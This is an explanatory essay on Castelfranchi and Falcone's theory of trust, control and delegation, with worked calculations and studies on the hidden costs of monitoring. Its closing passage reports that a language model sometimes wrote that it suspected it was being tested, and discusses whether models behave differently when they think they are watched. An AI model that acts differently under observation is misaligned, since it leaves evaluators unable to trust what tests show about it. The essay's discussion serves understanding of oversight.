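# Castelfranchi and Falcone on trust and control in delegation

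## What the authors mean by delegation, trust and control

Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone's theory of trust and control describes how one party comes to rely on another to get something done, and what happens to that reliance when the first party monitors the second. Both are cognitive scientists at Italy's National Research Council. Castelfranchi became a researcher there in 1971, according to his *Curriculum Vitae*, and later directed its cognitive science institute, ISTC-CNR. Falcone, a physics graduate according to ISTC-CNR's page *Rino Falcone*, has also directed the institute and coordinates its research group on trust.

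Around 2000, Castelfranchi and Falcone were working on software agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user without instructions at every step. In *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy* (1999), they argued that such agents would be useful mainly where the user cannot direct them, because the user lacks the local and current knowledge, the expertise or the reaction speed that the task requires. But the better an agent can solve problems and choose among options by itself, the more likely it is to deliver something other than what the user expected. They concluded that users need autonomous agents but cannot give up control of them completely.

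Castelfranchi and Falcone developed the theory over about a dozen years. *Principles of Trust for MAS. Cognitive Anatomy, Social Importance, and Quantification* (1998), a paper for a Paris conference on multi-agent systems (MAS, systems in which several agents interact), sets out the beliefs and goals that trust consists of, describes trust as a bet, and proposes a measure of it as a basis for deciding whether to delegate. They turned to control in *Trust and control* (2000), an article in the journal *Applied Artificial Intelligence*. Two papers followed in 2002: *Tuning the Agent Autonomy*, for a workshop in Edmonton on autonomy, delegation and control, and *Issues of trust and control on agent autonomy*, whose abstract repeats most of the 2000 abstract almost word for word. Their book *Trust Theory* (2010) reproduces the 1998 paper and covers trust, control and autonomy in its seventh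 chapter, which includes a subsection titled "Control Kills Trust".

### Evaluating, deciding and delegating

Suppose Anna has to give a talk in Lisbon on a Tuesday morning and asks an assistant to book the trip. Anna is the delegator, who relies on another to achieve a goal, and the assistant is the agent. Castelfranchi and Falcone call them x and y, trustor and trustee, or client and contractor, depending on the paper. The assistant may be a colleague or a program. The 1998 paper started from reliance on objects and tools, and Castelfranchi and Falcone (2020), in the handbook chapter *Trust*, still hold that people can trust instruments and technologies as well as other people.

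Falcone and Castelfranchi define delegation as needing or liking an action of another agent and including it in one's own plan. Anna delegates a task, which they define as an action paired with the goal it should achieve. Here the action is the booking, and the goal is for Anna to be in Lisbon with a bed on Monday night. Anyone who delegates an action also delegates some result of it. Someone who names only a result still delegates at least one action that would produce it, possibly without knowing which.

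Delegation under this definition doesn't require a request. If Anna plans to take the airport bus, she already delegates to the driver in a weak sense, because the driver doesn't know about her and will make the run anyway. With the assistant, she has an agreement. The assistant knows that she is relying on the booking, accepts the task and makes a commitment to her. She can dictate every detail, or she can use open delegation, stating the result and leaving the method to the assistant.

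In their 2010 book, Castelfranchi and Falcone distinguish several things called "trust" that lead up to the request. In the basic sense, trust is an attitude. Anna thinks the assistant is good at this kind of job and expects the assistant to behave accordingly, and she can hold that attitude for years without a trip to book. In a richer sense, trust is her decision to rely on the assistant for this trip. She then acts on that decision by sending the request and, by the conditions in the 1999 paper, adopting the aim of not doing the booking herself. This act creates a social relation between the two. One layer doesn't guarantee the next, since Anna may think highly of the assistant and still book the flight herself because she likes to choose her seat.

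In 1958 the psychologist Morton Deutsch reserved the word "trust" for situations in which a disappointment would do more harm than a success would do good. Castelfranchi and Falcone reject that restriction in their conference paper *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability* (2000). They argue that greater risks require more trust, but that the small risks common in everyday decisions also require some. They therefore treat trust as an attitude that comes in degrees, expressed as a number between 0 and 1 and computed from how strongly the delegator holds the beliefs that make up trust. Anna must still make a yes-or-no decision about whether to send the request. How much trust she needs depends partly on her readiness to accept risk, so two people with the same opinion of the same assistant can decide differently without either misjudging it.

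### The beliefs that make up trust

Trust requires a goal. If Anna did not care whether she got to Lisbon, she would have nothing to trust the assistant for. Trust consists of beliefs, and Castelfranchi and Falcone list the main ones in the Hawaii paper.

Competence is the belief that the agent can do the job. For the assistant, this means believing that it knows how to find a flight that lands on Monday and can pay for it. Disposition is the belief that the agent will actually do the job. Castelfranchi and Falcone call an agent with its own goals and beliefs a cognitive agent. A delegator can predict what such an agent will do only by forming a view of its mind, and disposition then splits into two beliefs. Willingness is the belief that the agent has decided and intends to do the task. Persistence is the belief that this intention will last, with no serious conflict to change the agent's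 mind. A colleague who sincerely means to book on Friday, but drops the matter when the director calls with something urgent, is willing but not persistent. Castelfranchi and Falcone also include the belief that the agent is self-confident, meaning that it knows it can do the task, because someone who doubts his own ability is hard to trust.

Dependence concerns Anna's position more than the assistant's qualities. She believes either that she needs the assistant, perhaps because only it can log in to her employer's booking system, or that she is better off with its help than without it. The authors call the first strong dependence and the second weak dependence. Finally, fulfilment is the belief that the goal will come about, in this case thanks to the agent. A person can hold this belief without trusting any particular agent, since they may confidently expect a welcome event without knowing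 what will cause it.

The distinction between competence and disposition matters because a delegator who doubts one has to respond differently from a delegator who doubts the other. Training may help an assistant who mixes up time zones, but it will do little for one who won't make the effort. Anna doesn't need a long record of earlier trips to judge either. Castelfranchi and Falcone object to theories that reduce trust to learning from repeated dealings, and they count observation, reasoning, social stereotypes, reputation and what other people tell her among the sources of her beliefs.

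Hardly anyone goes through such a list before asking for a train ticket. Castelfranchi and Falcone allow for this in their 2010 book by presenting the explicit model as an ideal type for analysis. They say that in routine trust, or trust that a person merely feels, the same ingredients are present only tacitly or potentially. This is reasonable for habits, but it makes the list harder to test, since a person who reports none of these beliefs may still count as having them tacitly. The list is best read as an analysis of what trust involves, which they reached by examining the concept and how people use it.

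### Strict trust and broad trust

Anna's arrival in Lisbon depends on more than the assistant. Seats must be available, the booking site must work, and the airline's staff must not go on strike. In the Hawaii paper, Castelfranchi and Falcone divide the causes of success into internal ones, which belong to the agent (competence, willingness and persistence), and external ones, which belong to the situation (opportunities, resources and the absence of interference).

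Strict trust is trust in the agent's competence and willingness to do the task, so it covers only the internal causes. Broad trust is the expectation that the goal will be achieved, taking into account the agent, the circumstances and any control. The authors' terms vary a little. Strict trust is called "internal trust" in the Hawaii paper and "trust in y" in the journal article of the same year, while broad trust is called "global trust" in both and "broad" in a heading of the 2010 book. The distinction between internal and external causes is also not perfectly clear, because skill at recognizing and using opportunities is a quality of the agent. An assistant who finds a route through Porto when the strike begins therefore deserves strict trust for coping with an external event.

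Castelfranchi and Falcone argue that trust is more than a subjective probability that things will go well. If it were only that, they grant, the economist Oliver Williamson would be right that the notion of trust adds nothing to the calculation of risk in commerce, and the word could be dropped. But the probability has to come from somewhere. They imagine an anxious father whose daughter is out with a young man from his son's school. The father does not ask his son for the probability of an assault. He asks about the young man's character, upbringing and morals, because he can form an expectation from those. A theory that starts with the probability cannot explain why this information is relevant and the colour of the young man's car is not.

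The split between internal and external causes supports two further arguments. Suppose Anna puts the chance of success at 60 per cent in two cases. In the first, she has complete confidence in the assistant but expects a strike. In the second, flights are plentiful but the assistant is careless. Castelfranchi and Falcone argue that a delegator might rely on the agent in one case and refuse in the other, because people differ in how they react to weak trust in an agent, even when the overall risk is the same. They also argue that the remedies differ. Anna needs a refundable ticket or a second route to deal with the strike, but she has to work on the assistant's motivation or skill to deal with carelessness.

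The argument from remedies is the stronger of the two. Castelfranchi and Falcone offer two imagined remarks and no data for the claim about decisions, and a delegator who cared only about odds and payoffs would treat the two cases alike. But even that delegator would need to know what causes the 60 per cent before trying to raise it.

Strict trust and favourable circumstances can also make up for each other. Anna needs less trust in the assistant when the surroundings are safe, and if she trusts the assistant strongly, she can accept less safe surroundings, with less outside monitoring and authority. Castelfranchi and Falcone therefore object to the common remark that surveillance or a contract "replaces" trust, because it treats strict trust as the whole of trust. On their account, if Anna asks for a contract because she doubts the assistant, she still ends up trusting that she will get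 to Lisbon, but on different grounds.

### Control, and four claims about it

Control means checking whether a task is going as it should and acting on deviations. It consists of monitoring, which gathers information about the agent's work, and intervention, which changes, stops or repairs that work. Anna monitors when she asks to see the itinerary before the assistant pays, and she intervenes when she has the flight changed. Falcone and Castelfranchi gave a narrower formal definition in 1999. It covered only checking that an action had succeeded or that a state of the world held, although elsewhere in the same paper they equated control with monitoring and intervention together. They also noted that the delegator need not do the checking. Anna can do it herself, leave it to the assistant, give it to a third party or drop it.

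The journal article of 2000 begins from a familiar opinion, that where there is control there is no trust. Castelfranchi and Falcone accept it for strict trust, then qualify even that, because control can alter the agent's behaviour as well as inform the delegator about it. Some control works by influencing the agent beforehand and some by correcting what has gone wrong. Their position comes down to four claims:

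1. Control opposes strict trust, in that Anna, when she insists on seeing every itinerary, is to that extent not relying on the assistant's own competence and willingness.
2. Control completes broad trust, because checks and guarantees can make Anna confident enough to delegate when her trust in the assistant alone would fall short.
3. Control needs trust of its own: in the checks, in whoever carries them out, in the assistant's conduct under monitoring, and in any authority that stands behind the arrangement.
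4. Control can change strict trust in either direction, since depending on the circumstances it makes the agent more reliable or less.

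## Deciding whether trust and control together are enough to delegate

Anna can book the trip herself, hand it to the assistant, or hand it over and monitor the result. To choose, she has to combine what she believes about the assistant and the circumstances into one judgement. Castelfranchi and Falcone proposed a way to calculate it.

### The degree of trust

Anna gives each of her beliefs a number between 0 and 1 for its credibility, meaning how strongly she holds it. In the Hawaii paper, Castelfranchi and Falcone multiply the numbers:

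degree of trust = opportunity × competence × willingness × persistence

Opportunity stands for the external causes of success, and the other three factors for the internal ones. (In the formula itself the authors write "ability" for competence and "intend" for willingness.)

Suppose Anna puts opportunity at 0.95, competence at 0.9, willingness at 0.9 and persistence at 0.8. The product is about 0.62, so although she rates the assistant highly on each condition, she should expect nearly four such trips in ten to go wrong. The product is low because success requires all four conditions. If any one of them is zero, the product is zero, so Anna would have no trust in a devoted assistant for this task if the assistant could not book a flight. Reading 0.62 as a chance of success goes slightly beyond Castelfranchi and Falcone, for whom credibility combines the subjective probability of a fact with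 trust in the belief itself.

Castelfranchi and Falcone assume that the factors are independent. This is hard to reconcile with their remark, in the same paper, that a delegator's confidence in the surroundings can change her confidence in the agent. Failures may also have a common cause. For example, an overworked assistant is both more careless and more likely to abandon the job, and in that case 0.62 underestimates the chance of success. Given Anna's four numbers, that chance could be anywhere from 0.55, if the failures never coincide, to 0.80, if they overlap as much as possible.

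In a later paper, *Transitivity in Trust*, Falcone and Castelfranchi no longer insist on multiplication. They require only a function that preserves monotonicity, so that a stronger belief in one component never lowers the total. This requirement is easier to defend, but it doesn't settle particular cases, because a plain average also meets it. If Anna averages opportunity (0.95), competence (0.9) and the product of willingness and persistence (0.72), she gets 0.86 instead of the 0.62 she gets by multiplying, which may be enough to reverse her decision. Averaging is also flawed, because it would give the devoted but incompetent assistant a fair amount of trust.

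### The threshold and the limit on damage

Anna delegates if the degree of trust exceeds a threshold. Falcone and Castelfranchi give 0.95 as an example of strong trust, and 0.6 against a threshold of 0.55 as an example of trust that is just sufficient. For simplicity, they let the threshold depend only on Anna's character, such as whether she is prudent or reckless.

The decision also depends on the stakes. In the Hawaii paper, Castelfranchi and Falcone hold that a delegator has the right degree of trust when the risk she accepts in case of failure is smaller than the utility she expects from success. Their full equation also accounts for alternatives, such as using another agent. Leaving those aside, if a missed talk would harm Anna four times as much as a good booking would benefit her, she needs four successes to offset one failure, so her threshold is 0.8. At 0.62 she should not send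 the request, but someone with a threshold of 0.55 would.

Castelfranchi and Falcone add a separate limit on acceptable damage. Some losses are so large that a delegator will not risk them, however unlikely they are and however much she stands to gain. Suppose the assistant can book only with the password to the department's account, and a mistake could empty it. If Anna cannot tolerate that loss, she won't delegate even if her degree of trust is 0.99. This departs from maximizing expected utility, under which any finite loss is worth risking if it is unlikely enough or the gain is large enough. The limit also gives her a reason to choose a different kind of safeguard, such as a spending cap on the account, which may bring the worst loss within her limit even if it doesn't make a correct booking more likely.

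None of this protects Anna from bad inputs. Castelfranchi and Falcone use "faith" for the part of a delegator's positive beliefs that lacks evidence, and faith counts towards the degree of trust as much as well-founded belief does. They describe two kinds of over-confidence. Anna may overestimate the assistant, or she may judge it correctly and accept too much risk.

### Adding control to the calculation

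The formula has no term for control, so control has to be added. Anna arranges to see the itinerary on Friday, while there is still time to change it. This is corrective control, meant to prevent or repair the damage once the agent has erred. Suppose the check repairs 60 per cent of failures in time, and the assistant works as it would have without the check. Of the 38 per cent of trips that would have gone wrong, 40 per cent still do, so the chance of success is 1 − 0.38 × 0.4, or about 0.85. That is above Anna's threshold of 0.8, so she can delegate.

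The check does not change Anna's strict trust, because the three factors that belong to the assistant multiply to 0.65 with or without it. It raises her broad trust, the expectation that she will get to Lisbon, from 0.62 to 0.85, and in this sense control complements trust. Control also substitutes for trust here, because Anna needs strict trust of only about 0.53 to reach her threshold with the check, compared with about 0.84 without it.

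Management scholars have long debated whether trust and control are substitutes or complements. Costa and Bijlsma-Frankema, in *Trust and Control Interrelations*, concluded that various attempts had found no consistent evidence that trust and formal control replace each other. They cite one study in which members of work teams who trusted each other more monitored each other less, and another in which employees who trusted their managers more were monitored more by them. These findings needn't conflict, because only the first study measured the trust of the people doing the monitoring. Castelfranchi and Falcone's claim about strict trust concerns the delegator, so the team study is the closer test, and it agrees with them. Lumineau, Long and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Control and Trust Dynamics in and between Organizations*, still call it the field's core challenge to establish when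 control and trust complement, undermine or replace each other.

How many failures a check can repair depends on why they happen. Suppose three of Anna's factors stand at 0.98 and the fourth at 0.66. The product is 0.62 whichever factor is the weak one, but the Friday check does more for her in some cases than in others:

- If competence is weak, the assistant may book the wrong month. Anna will see the mistake on Friday and can correct it.
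- If willingness or persistence is weak, there may be no itinerary to look at. Unless she can motivate the assistant, she has to set a date after which she books the trip herself.
- If opportunity is weak because of a likely strike, the itinerary may be flawless and the check will find nothing, so she still needs the second route. Perfecting the assistant's competence would raise the total only from 0.62 to 0.63.

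### Calculated risk without the word "trust"

The economist Williamson (1993), in *Calculativeness, Trust, and Economic Organization*, accepts calculations of this kind but objects to calling the result trust. Cohen (2014), in *Genuine, non-calculative trust with calculative antecedents*, largely defends Williamson but offers a definition of trust that avoids his objection.

One of Williamson's examples came from the sociologist James Coleman. A Norwegian shipowner who had to pay an Amsterdam shipyard for repairs telephoned Hambros, a London merchant bank, and a manager there lent him £200,000 without a contract. Coleman called this trust, but he also analysed it as a bet that a rational person should take if the odds are good enough for the stakes. Williamson answered that the calculation alone explained the loan, because the bank knew the shipowner better than its rivals did and had the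 best prospect of future business with him.

Castelfranchi and Falcone reply with the case of the anxious father, who needs grounds for his estimate. They add that a theory should explain how training, promises, friendship, contracts and control can raise the chance of success. Economists can translate some of these into incentives, but Castelfranchi and Falcone object that this leaves out the agent's ability and self-confidence and doesn't explain how learning about a norm can give someone a new goal.

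The reply gives good reasons for considering the factors but weaker ones for using the word "trust". An economist could treat opportunity, competence, willingness and persistence as components of risk, much as an engineer estimates a pump's reliability from its parts. That economist would choose the same remedies as Anna without mentioning trust.

Cohen extends Williamson's charge to any definition of trust as a favourable expectation combined with a readiness to take the risk, even when the expectation comes from a gut feeling. Since Castelfranchi and Falcone describe the decision to trust as a bet grounded in beliefs, the charge appears to apply to their account too. Cohen proposes that to trust someone is to rely on their commitment. Two firms that deal without a contract may look alike from outside, even though one is betting on its partner's profit motive and the other is relying on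 its partner's word. On this definition, Anna trusts the assistant if she relies on its promise to book the trip, but she is only betting if she expects the booking because the assistant has nothing better to do on Friday.

### Contracts and the absence of trust

Management researchers most often use the definition of trust from a 1995 article by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman. They define it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the other will do something important to the trustor, whether or not the trustor can monitor or control that party. By this definition Anna does not trust the assistant, because at 0.62 she is willing to delegate only with the Friday check. If her threshold were 0.55, she would delegate even without the check, and she could count as trusting the assistant even if she also looked at the itinerary.

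Williamson held that genuine trust, which he confined to personal relationships, requires the absence of monitoring. According to a 2020 post on the University of Oxford law faculty's blog, philosophers generally hold the milder view that trust requires not monitoring the other person constantly.

These views lead to the objection to Castelfranchi and Falcone that it seems perverse to describe a contract as a way of producing trust, since people write contracts because they lack it. Cohen argues that someone who requires a contract that can compel the other party has not relied on that party's commitment, and so has not trusted them. He allows for degrees of trust, since a person can give up some safeguards and keep others.

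Evidence suggests that contracts do substitute for missing trust. *Trust and Contracts* (2020), a study of consulting contracts in the United States, found that contracts became more complex and covered more contingencies after a shock reduced trust between the parties. But this doesn't settle the disagreement, which is over what to call the client's state of mind after signing the contract. Castelfranchi and Falcone agree that control opposes strict trust, so they would also expect a client who trusts a consultant less to want a longer contract.

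Castelfranchi and Falcone claim that control also requires trust. Suppose Anna will be teaching on Friday and asks a colleague to read the itinerary for her. She has to trust that the colleague will notice a wrong month, that the confirmation email shows the real booking, that the travel office will honour its refund rules, and that the assistant won't show the colleague one itinerary and buy another.

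These expectations determine whether the earlier calculation holds. If the colleague notices 75 per cent of failures and the travel office can fix 80 per cent of those in time, the arrangement repairs 60 per cent of failures, as the example assumed. If Anna thinks it will repair less than about 48 per cent, her estimated chance of success falls below 0.8 and she again refuses to delegate.

The reply to the contract objection may succeed only by stretching the word "trust". To test this, we can replace "trust" with "expecting success". The claim that control completes broad trust then means that checks make success more likely, and the claim that control needs trust means that anyone who relies on a check expects it to work. People who raise the contract objection can accept both. For the email and the booking system, the reply amounts to little more than these two claims.

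Castelfranchi and Falcone's theory allowed for trust in tools from the beginning, so they did not widen the word "trust" just to win this argument. In the introduction to their 2010 book, they also decline to say that trust is absent wherever contracts, laws or authorities are involved, and they treat moral and purely personal trust as important types among others. Their usage is consistent, but that does not show that a narrower use of the word is wrong.

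The reply is stronger where control depends on people. If Anna relies on her colleague's competence and word without checking up on the colleague, that is trust even by Cohen's definition. She could ask a third person to check the colleague, but then she would be relying on that person, and the checking has to stop at some point. The contract objection is therefore right about the assistant, whom Anna does not trust enough to leave alone, but wrong if it implies that control lets her manage without trusting anyone.

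### Trust and control as a duality

The sociologist Guido Möllering described the same dependence without extending the word "trust" to cover control. In *The Trust/Control Duality* (2005), he asks how people form positive expectations of others who could harm them. He speaks of control when the expectation rests on social structures that influence the other person, such as rules, customs and contracts, and of trust when it rests on the other person's good will. He argues that trust and control assume, refer to and create each other, but that neither is a form of the other. His "positive expectations" overlap with much of Castelfranchi and Falcone's broad trust, but they concern only how people will behave, so they would not cover a broken booking site.

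Möllering illustrates this with the diary of Heiner Lindner, a German publisher. In spring 1999 Lindner negotiated for a book by Oskar Lafontaine, who had just resigned as finance minister. By Lindner's account, they closed the deal by telephone and put off signing until they met the following Tuesday, because he considered the written contract a formality. He then lost the book and publicly accused Lafontaine of dishonesty, which Lafontaine denied. Lindner had relied on the trade's rule that bidding ends once an author has chosen a publisher, and on Lafontaine's willingness to follow it. He trusted Lafontaine enough to do without a signature, and having a deal increased that trust.

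This is a problem for the worked example, in which Anna first settles her beliefs about the assistant and then adds a check that doesn't change them. Lindner's beliefs about Lafontaine, by contrast, shaped his choice of safeguards and were shaped by it throughout. Möllering also differs from Castelfranchi and Falcone over the uncertainty that remains. If the chance of success is 0.85, Anna still has about a 15 per cent chance of missing her talk. On Castelfranchi and Falcone's account, she accepts that risk because the total is above her threshold. Möllering thinks she must also set the doubt aside, which he calls suspension or a leap of faith.

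The evidence for Möllering's account is thin. It is one diary by the disappointed party, which he uses as an illustration, not as a reliable record of events. He concedes that the duality may work better as a description than as an explanation. The duality also gives Anna no rule for deciding whether to send the request. Castelfranchi and Falcone's formula gives her one, but the figure of 0.85 depends on the assistant working the same way when it knows someone will look at the itinerary.

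## Predicting how the agent will respond to being controlled

An assistant who knows that Anna will check the itinerary on Friday may take more care over it, or may resent the check and take less. Anna has to predict the response before she announces the check, because her estimates of the assistant's willingness and persistence may no longer be accurate afterwards.

The problem arises only when the agent knows about the delegation. The driver of the airport bus does not know that Anna is relying on the bus, and so cannot be encouraged by her confidence or offended by her doubts.

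### Influencing control and corrective control

The Friday check has so far served only as corrective control, which Castelfranchi and Falcone also call "safety, correction, or adjustment control". In the 2000 article they contrast it with influencing or "pushing" control, which aims to prevent violations and mistakes.

Influencing control works through the agent's beliefs. The assistant has to believe that Anna will look and care what she finds. An assistant who expects her to read the itinerary on Friday will be careful on Thursday, even if she forgets to read it. If she reads it secretly, she has no influence. She doesn't need the power to change the booking, as long as the assistant values her good opinion or fears a complaint. Influencing control mostly affects willingness and persistence. It may also reduce slips of attention, but it won't prevent errors by an assistant who doesn't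 understand time zones.

Corrective control doesn't depend on what the assistant believes. The airline could copy Anna into every confirmation email without the assistant knowing, and she could still catch a booking for the wrong month. But she needs to see the mistake in time and have the power to fix it. If she first sees the itinerary at the airport on Monday, it is too late to make her talk. Seeing it on Friday doesn't help either if the ticket is non-refundable and the other flights are full.

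The Friday check can both influence the assistant and let Anna correct mistakes, but she should assess these two functions separately. If she announces a check on a booking that nobody can change, the check is purely influencing control, so its value depends entirely on how the assistant reacts. If she gets a copy of the confirmation for a refundable ticket without telling the assistant, the control is purely corrective, and the assistant's reaction matters only if the assistant finds out.

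### Surveillance or responsibility

Instead of monitoring the assistant, Anna could tell it that it is in full charge of the trip and that she won't look at anything before Monday, hoping that it will feel responsible for the result. Philosophers use the term "therapeutic trust" for trust meant to make the other person more trustworthy, as when a parent lends a teenager the car. If this works, it works because the parent has accepted a real risk and the teenager knows it. Putting a tracking device in the car would reduce the risk, but it would also show the teenager that the parent trusts them less.

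Surveillance and conferred responsibility are both meant to make the assistant more willing and persistent, but they rest on opposite predictions about what will do so. Anna's earlier figures show how much depends on the prediction. Without control, her degree of trust was 0.62, below the threshold of 0.8. Suppose announcing the check could leave the assistant's work unchanged, raise persistence from 0.8 to 0.95, or lower willingness from 0.9 to 0.6. The last column assumes, as before, that the check repairs 60 per cent of failures.

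| Assistant's response to the check | Degree of trust | Chance of success with repairs |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.62 | 0.85 |
| Persistence rises to 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Willingness falls to 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.76 |

If the assistant resents the check, Anna can no longer delegate, although she could have if it had not minded. Checking still raises her chance of success from 0.62 to 0.76, because her repairs more than make up for the harm done by the resentment. This advantage depends on the repair rate, and 60 per cent is probably too optimistic here because an unwilling assistant may produce no itinerary for her to correct. If the rate is below about 35 per cent, she would do better not to check. If she cannot repair anything, monitoring a resentful assistant only lowers her chance of success, from 0.62 to 0.41.

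Anna needs only a rough forecast. With repairs at 60 per cent and the other factors unchanged, she stays above her threshold as long as the assistant's willingness is at least about 0.73. The assistant may also become more persistent but less willing, finishing the job because Anna is watching but doing no more than it has to. Even if persistence rises to 0.95, surveillance without repairs does harm if willingness drops below about 0.76.

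Conferring responsibility instead of checking the work requires more motivation from the agent, because it gives up the repairs that checks allow. In Anna's example, opportunity and competence multiply to 0.855, and the overall figure cannot exceed that however motivated her colleague is. To reach 0.8 without a check, willingness and persistence would each need to be about 0.97. Anna might reasonably expect that of a conscientious colleague who dislikes supervision, but it is a lot to expect from a single encouraging remark.

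### Control as a sign of distrust

The economists Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld tested whether control can defeat its own purpose by making the agent less willing. In the experiment they reported in *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006), students played a game in anonymous pairs. One player, the agent, had 120 points and decided how many to give to the other, the principal, who received two points for each point given. The principal first chose whether to enforce a minimum transfer or leave the agent free to give nothing. The minimum was 5, 10 or 20 points, depending on the group. Each agent named two transfers, one for each choice the principal might make, so Falk and Kosfeld could compare the same person's behaviour with and without control.

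A selfish agent gives nothing when free and the minimum when controlled, so a principal facing selfish agents should always enforce the minimum. Most economic theories predict the same even if some agents care about fairness. The results were different:

| Minimum the principal could enforce | Average transfer with control | Average transfer without control | Agents who gave less under control |
|---|---|---|---|
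| 5 | 12.2 | 25.1 | 64% |
| 10 | 17.5 | 23.0 | 57% |
| 20 | 25.4 | 26.7 | 42% |

Imposing a minimum of 5 points reduced the average transfer by more than half. The loss shrank as the minimum rose, because principals who imposed a low minimum showed as little confidence in the agent as those who imposed a high one but secured fewer points. At a minimum of 20, the difference was not statistically significant. Most principals seem to have foreseen this. A clear majority chose not to impose the minimum when it was 5 or 10, and about half did so when it was 20.

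In another treatment, all agents had to give at least 10 points and the principal had no choice about it. The negative effect of control disappeared, so the agents had apparently been reacting more to the principal's decision to control them than to the limit itself. If that holds outside the laboratory, an assistant may be less insulted by the Friday check if the travel office requires one for every booking than if Anna invents it for this trip.

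An impersonal rule may not remove the effect entirely. Ploner, Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer (2010), in *Hidden Costs of Control*, cite a study by Eckel, Grossman and Johnston in which people divided $20 between themselves and a charity. The experimenters, not the charity, required some people to give at least $2 and others at least $5. To compare the groups, the researchers counted every gift below $5 in the $2 group as $5. The $2 group still gave slightly more. The difference was small, but the higher minimum seems to have discouraged some giving even though it didn't express anyone's distrust.

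### How well the result holds up

Ploner, Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer doubted that the effect was as large as Falk and Kosfeld had found. They repeated the treatments with minimums of 5 and 10 in three experiments, two at Jena in Germany and one at Trento in Italy, with 364 students in all. They kept the conditions as close to the original as they could and used a slightly modified version of Falk and Kosfeld's software.

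Their results depend on two opposing effects of control. Suppose the minimum is 10. An agent who would freely give 4 points now has to give 10, so control raises the amount given by 6. Another agent would freely give 30 but reacts to being controlled by giving only 12, a hidden cost of 18 points. Control harms the principal only if such losses outweigh the gains across all agents, which depends on how many agents of each sort there are and how strongly they react.

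In the original experiment, the hidden costs outweighed the gains at both of these minimums. Ploner and colleagues found that some agents did give less under control, but these hidden costs were mostly small, and a principal who enforced the minimum seldom lost by it on average.

After the game, the same students answered Falk and Kosfeld's questionnaire about imaginary jobs. In every scenario, they reported significantly less motivation to work for an employer who controlled them than for one who trusted them, much as people had in the original study. Yet this dislike of control had barely shown in their own play. To find out why, Ploner and colleagues ran the game again with 228 students who received a flat fee however they played. This time, the hidden costs of control outweighed the benefits at both minimums. People seem to find it easy to punish a controlling boss when the boss is imaginary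 or only points are at stake. Anna should therefore be careful about asking the assistant how it would feel about a check, because its answer may exaggerate what it would do.

Since Falk and Kosfeld had paid their subjects according to their choices, the flat fee can't explain the original result. Ploner and colleagues attributed it to the particular students who took part, but could not say convincingly which of the students' characteristics mattered. Among students with economics training, the Germans were more averse to control than the Italians, but the two countries' other students did not differ significantly. Economics students were not significantly more averse than the rest in any of the comparisons.

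The repetitions are a good reason not to treat the original averages as typical, but they are a weaker guide to how Anna's assistant will react, because the players were strangers who met once. Ploner and colleagues cite psychological research in which working conditions strongly affect reactions to control, and close working relationships tend to leave people more autonomy than distant ones. They argue from this that anonymous players should have minded control very little. By the same reasoning, a colleague of ten years might mind it more than the students did.

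The game also differs from the Friday check because the principal enforces a limit but doesn't watch anyone work, and the agent needs only generosity, not skill or a good memory. The experiment is therefore evidence about the agent's willingness and about what a decision to control conveys. It can't show whether an assistant who expects an inspection will be less likely to drop the task when the director calls.

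### Monitoring at work

Ploner and colleagues cite field evidence from Nagin, Rebitzer, Sanders and Taylor that when an employer reduced monitoring, a significant share of employees took advantage of it, but a substantial share did not. For those who took advantage, monitoring had been working as influencing control. The others had not needed it to stay honest. An employer who applies one policy to everybody therefore has to accept some shirking or monitor some people who don't need it.

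In *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Work Outcomes* (2022), Daniel Ravid and colleagues pooled 94 independent samples, with more than 23,000 people in total, to estimate the average effects of technology that records and analyses what employees do. They found no evidence that it improved performance, and they found that it increased stress. Employees had more positive attitudes where employers monitored openly and less invasively.

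An average near zero is compatible with Castelfranchi and Falcone's claim that control can work in either direction, since gains and losses could cancel out. It is equally compatible with monitoring that makes little difference to anyone's work. The claim would be easier to test if they specified in advance when control leads to gains and when it leads to losses. Falk and Kosfeld's experiment suggests that the result may depend on whether the delegator chose the control or had it imposed on her, but this evidence comes from one treatment in one game.

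For Anna, the meta-analysis is mainly a reason not to rely on surveillance alone. In her example, even the favourable response raised the degree of trust only to 0.73, which was below the threshold. She crossed the threshold by adding the power to repair.

### What good behaviour under observation is worth as evidence

Suppose the assistant responds well, and Anna checks ten itineraries without finding a mistake. The assistant may have been careful because she was going to look, so this record may not justify more strict trust.

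The psychologist Lloyd Strickland studied this problem in a 1958 experiment, *Surveillance and Trust*. Participants supervised two workers and monitored one much more often than the other. Both workers produced the same amount. When the supervisors could later choose whom to monitor, they tended to keep watching the worker they had watched before. They had seen the less monitored worker perform without supervision, so they gave that worker credit for the output. They could attribute the other worker's output to their own monitoring, and while they kept monitoring, they couldn't find out whether that worker would have performed without it.

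Anna can learn little from the ten itineraries about how her assistant works without supervision. Suppose she thinks the assistant is equally likely to be conscientious or dependent on supervision. A conscientious assistant gets 95 per cent of bookings right whether or not she checks. A dependent one also gets 95 per cent right when expecting a check, but only 40 per cent otherwise. Both are equally likely to produce ten correct bookings under observation, so those bookings leave her estimate at 50:50. One correct booking that the assistant did not expect her to check raises the probability that the assistant is conscientious to about 70 per cent, and a second raises it to about 85 per cent. The success rate she can expect without supervision rises from about 68 per cent to 79 per cent after the first such booking and 87 per cent after the second.

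The supervised bookings are good evidence of competence, because they show that the assistant can find the right flight and pay for it. They also support broad trust for as long as the checks continue. They are much weaker evidence of how willing and persistent the assistant would be without the checks.

In *Tuning the Agent Autonomy*, Falcone and Castelfranchi reasoned that a delegator would not have to wonder how artificial agents would react to control, because their "psychology" would be "very simple". That was a reasonable expectation for the software agents of 2002, but it fits large language models poorly. In the system card it published with its language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic reported that the model sometimes wrote that it suspected it was being tested.

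Suspecting a test is different from resenting control. The finding doesn't show that oversight makes the model less willing to do its tasks, as the minimum transfer did with some of Falk and Kosfeld's students. Nor does it show by itself that the model would have acted differently if it hadn't suspected a test. But while that remains possible, the people running the test are in much the same position as Anna with her ten supervised bookings. Good behaviour shows them that the model can do the task properly, but gives them weaker grounds for strict trust in how it will work when nothing suggests a test.

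## Choosing how much to monitor and when to intervene

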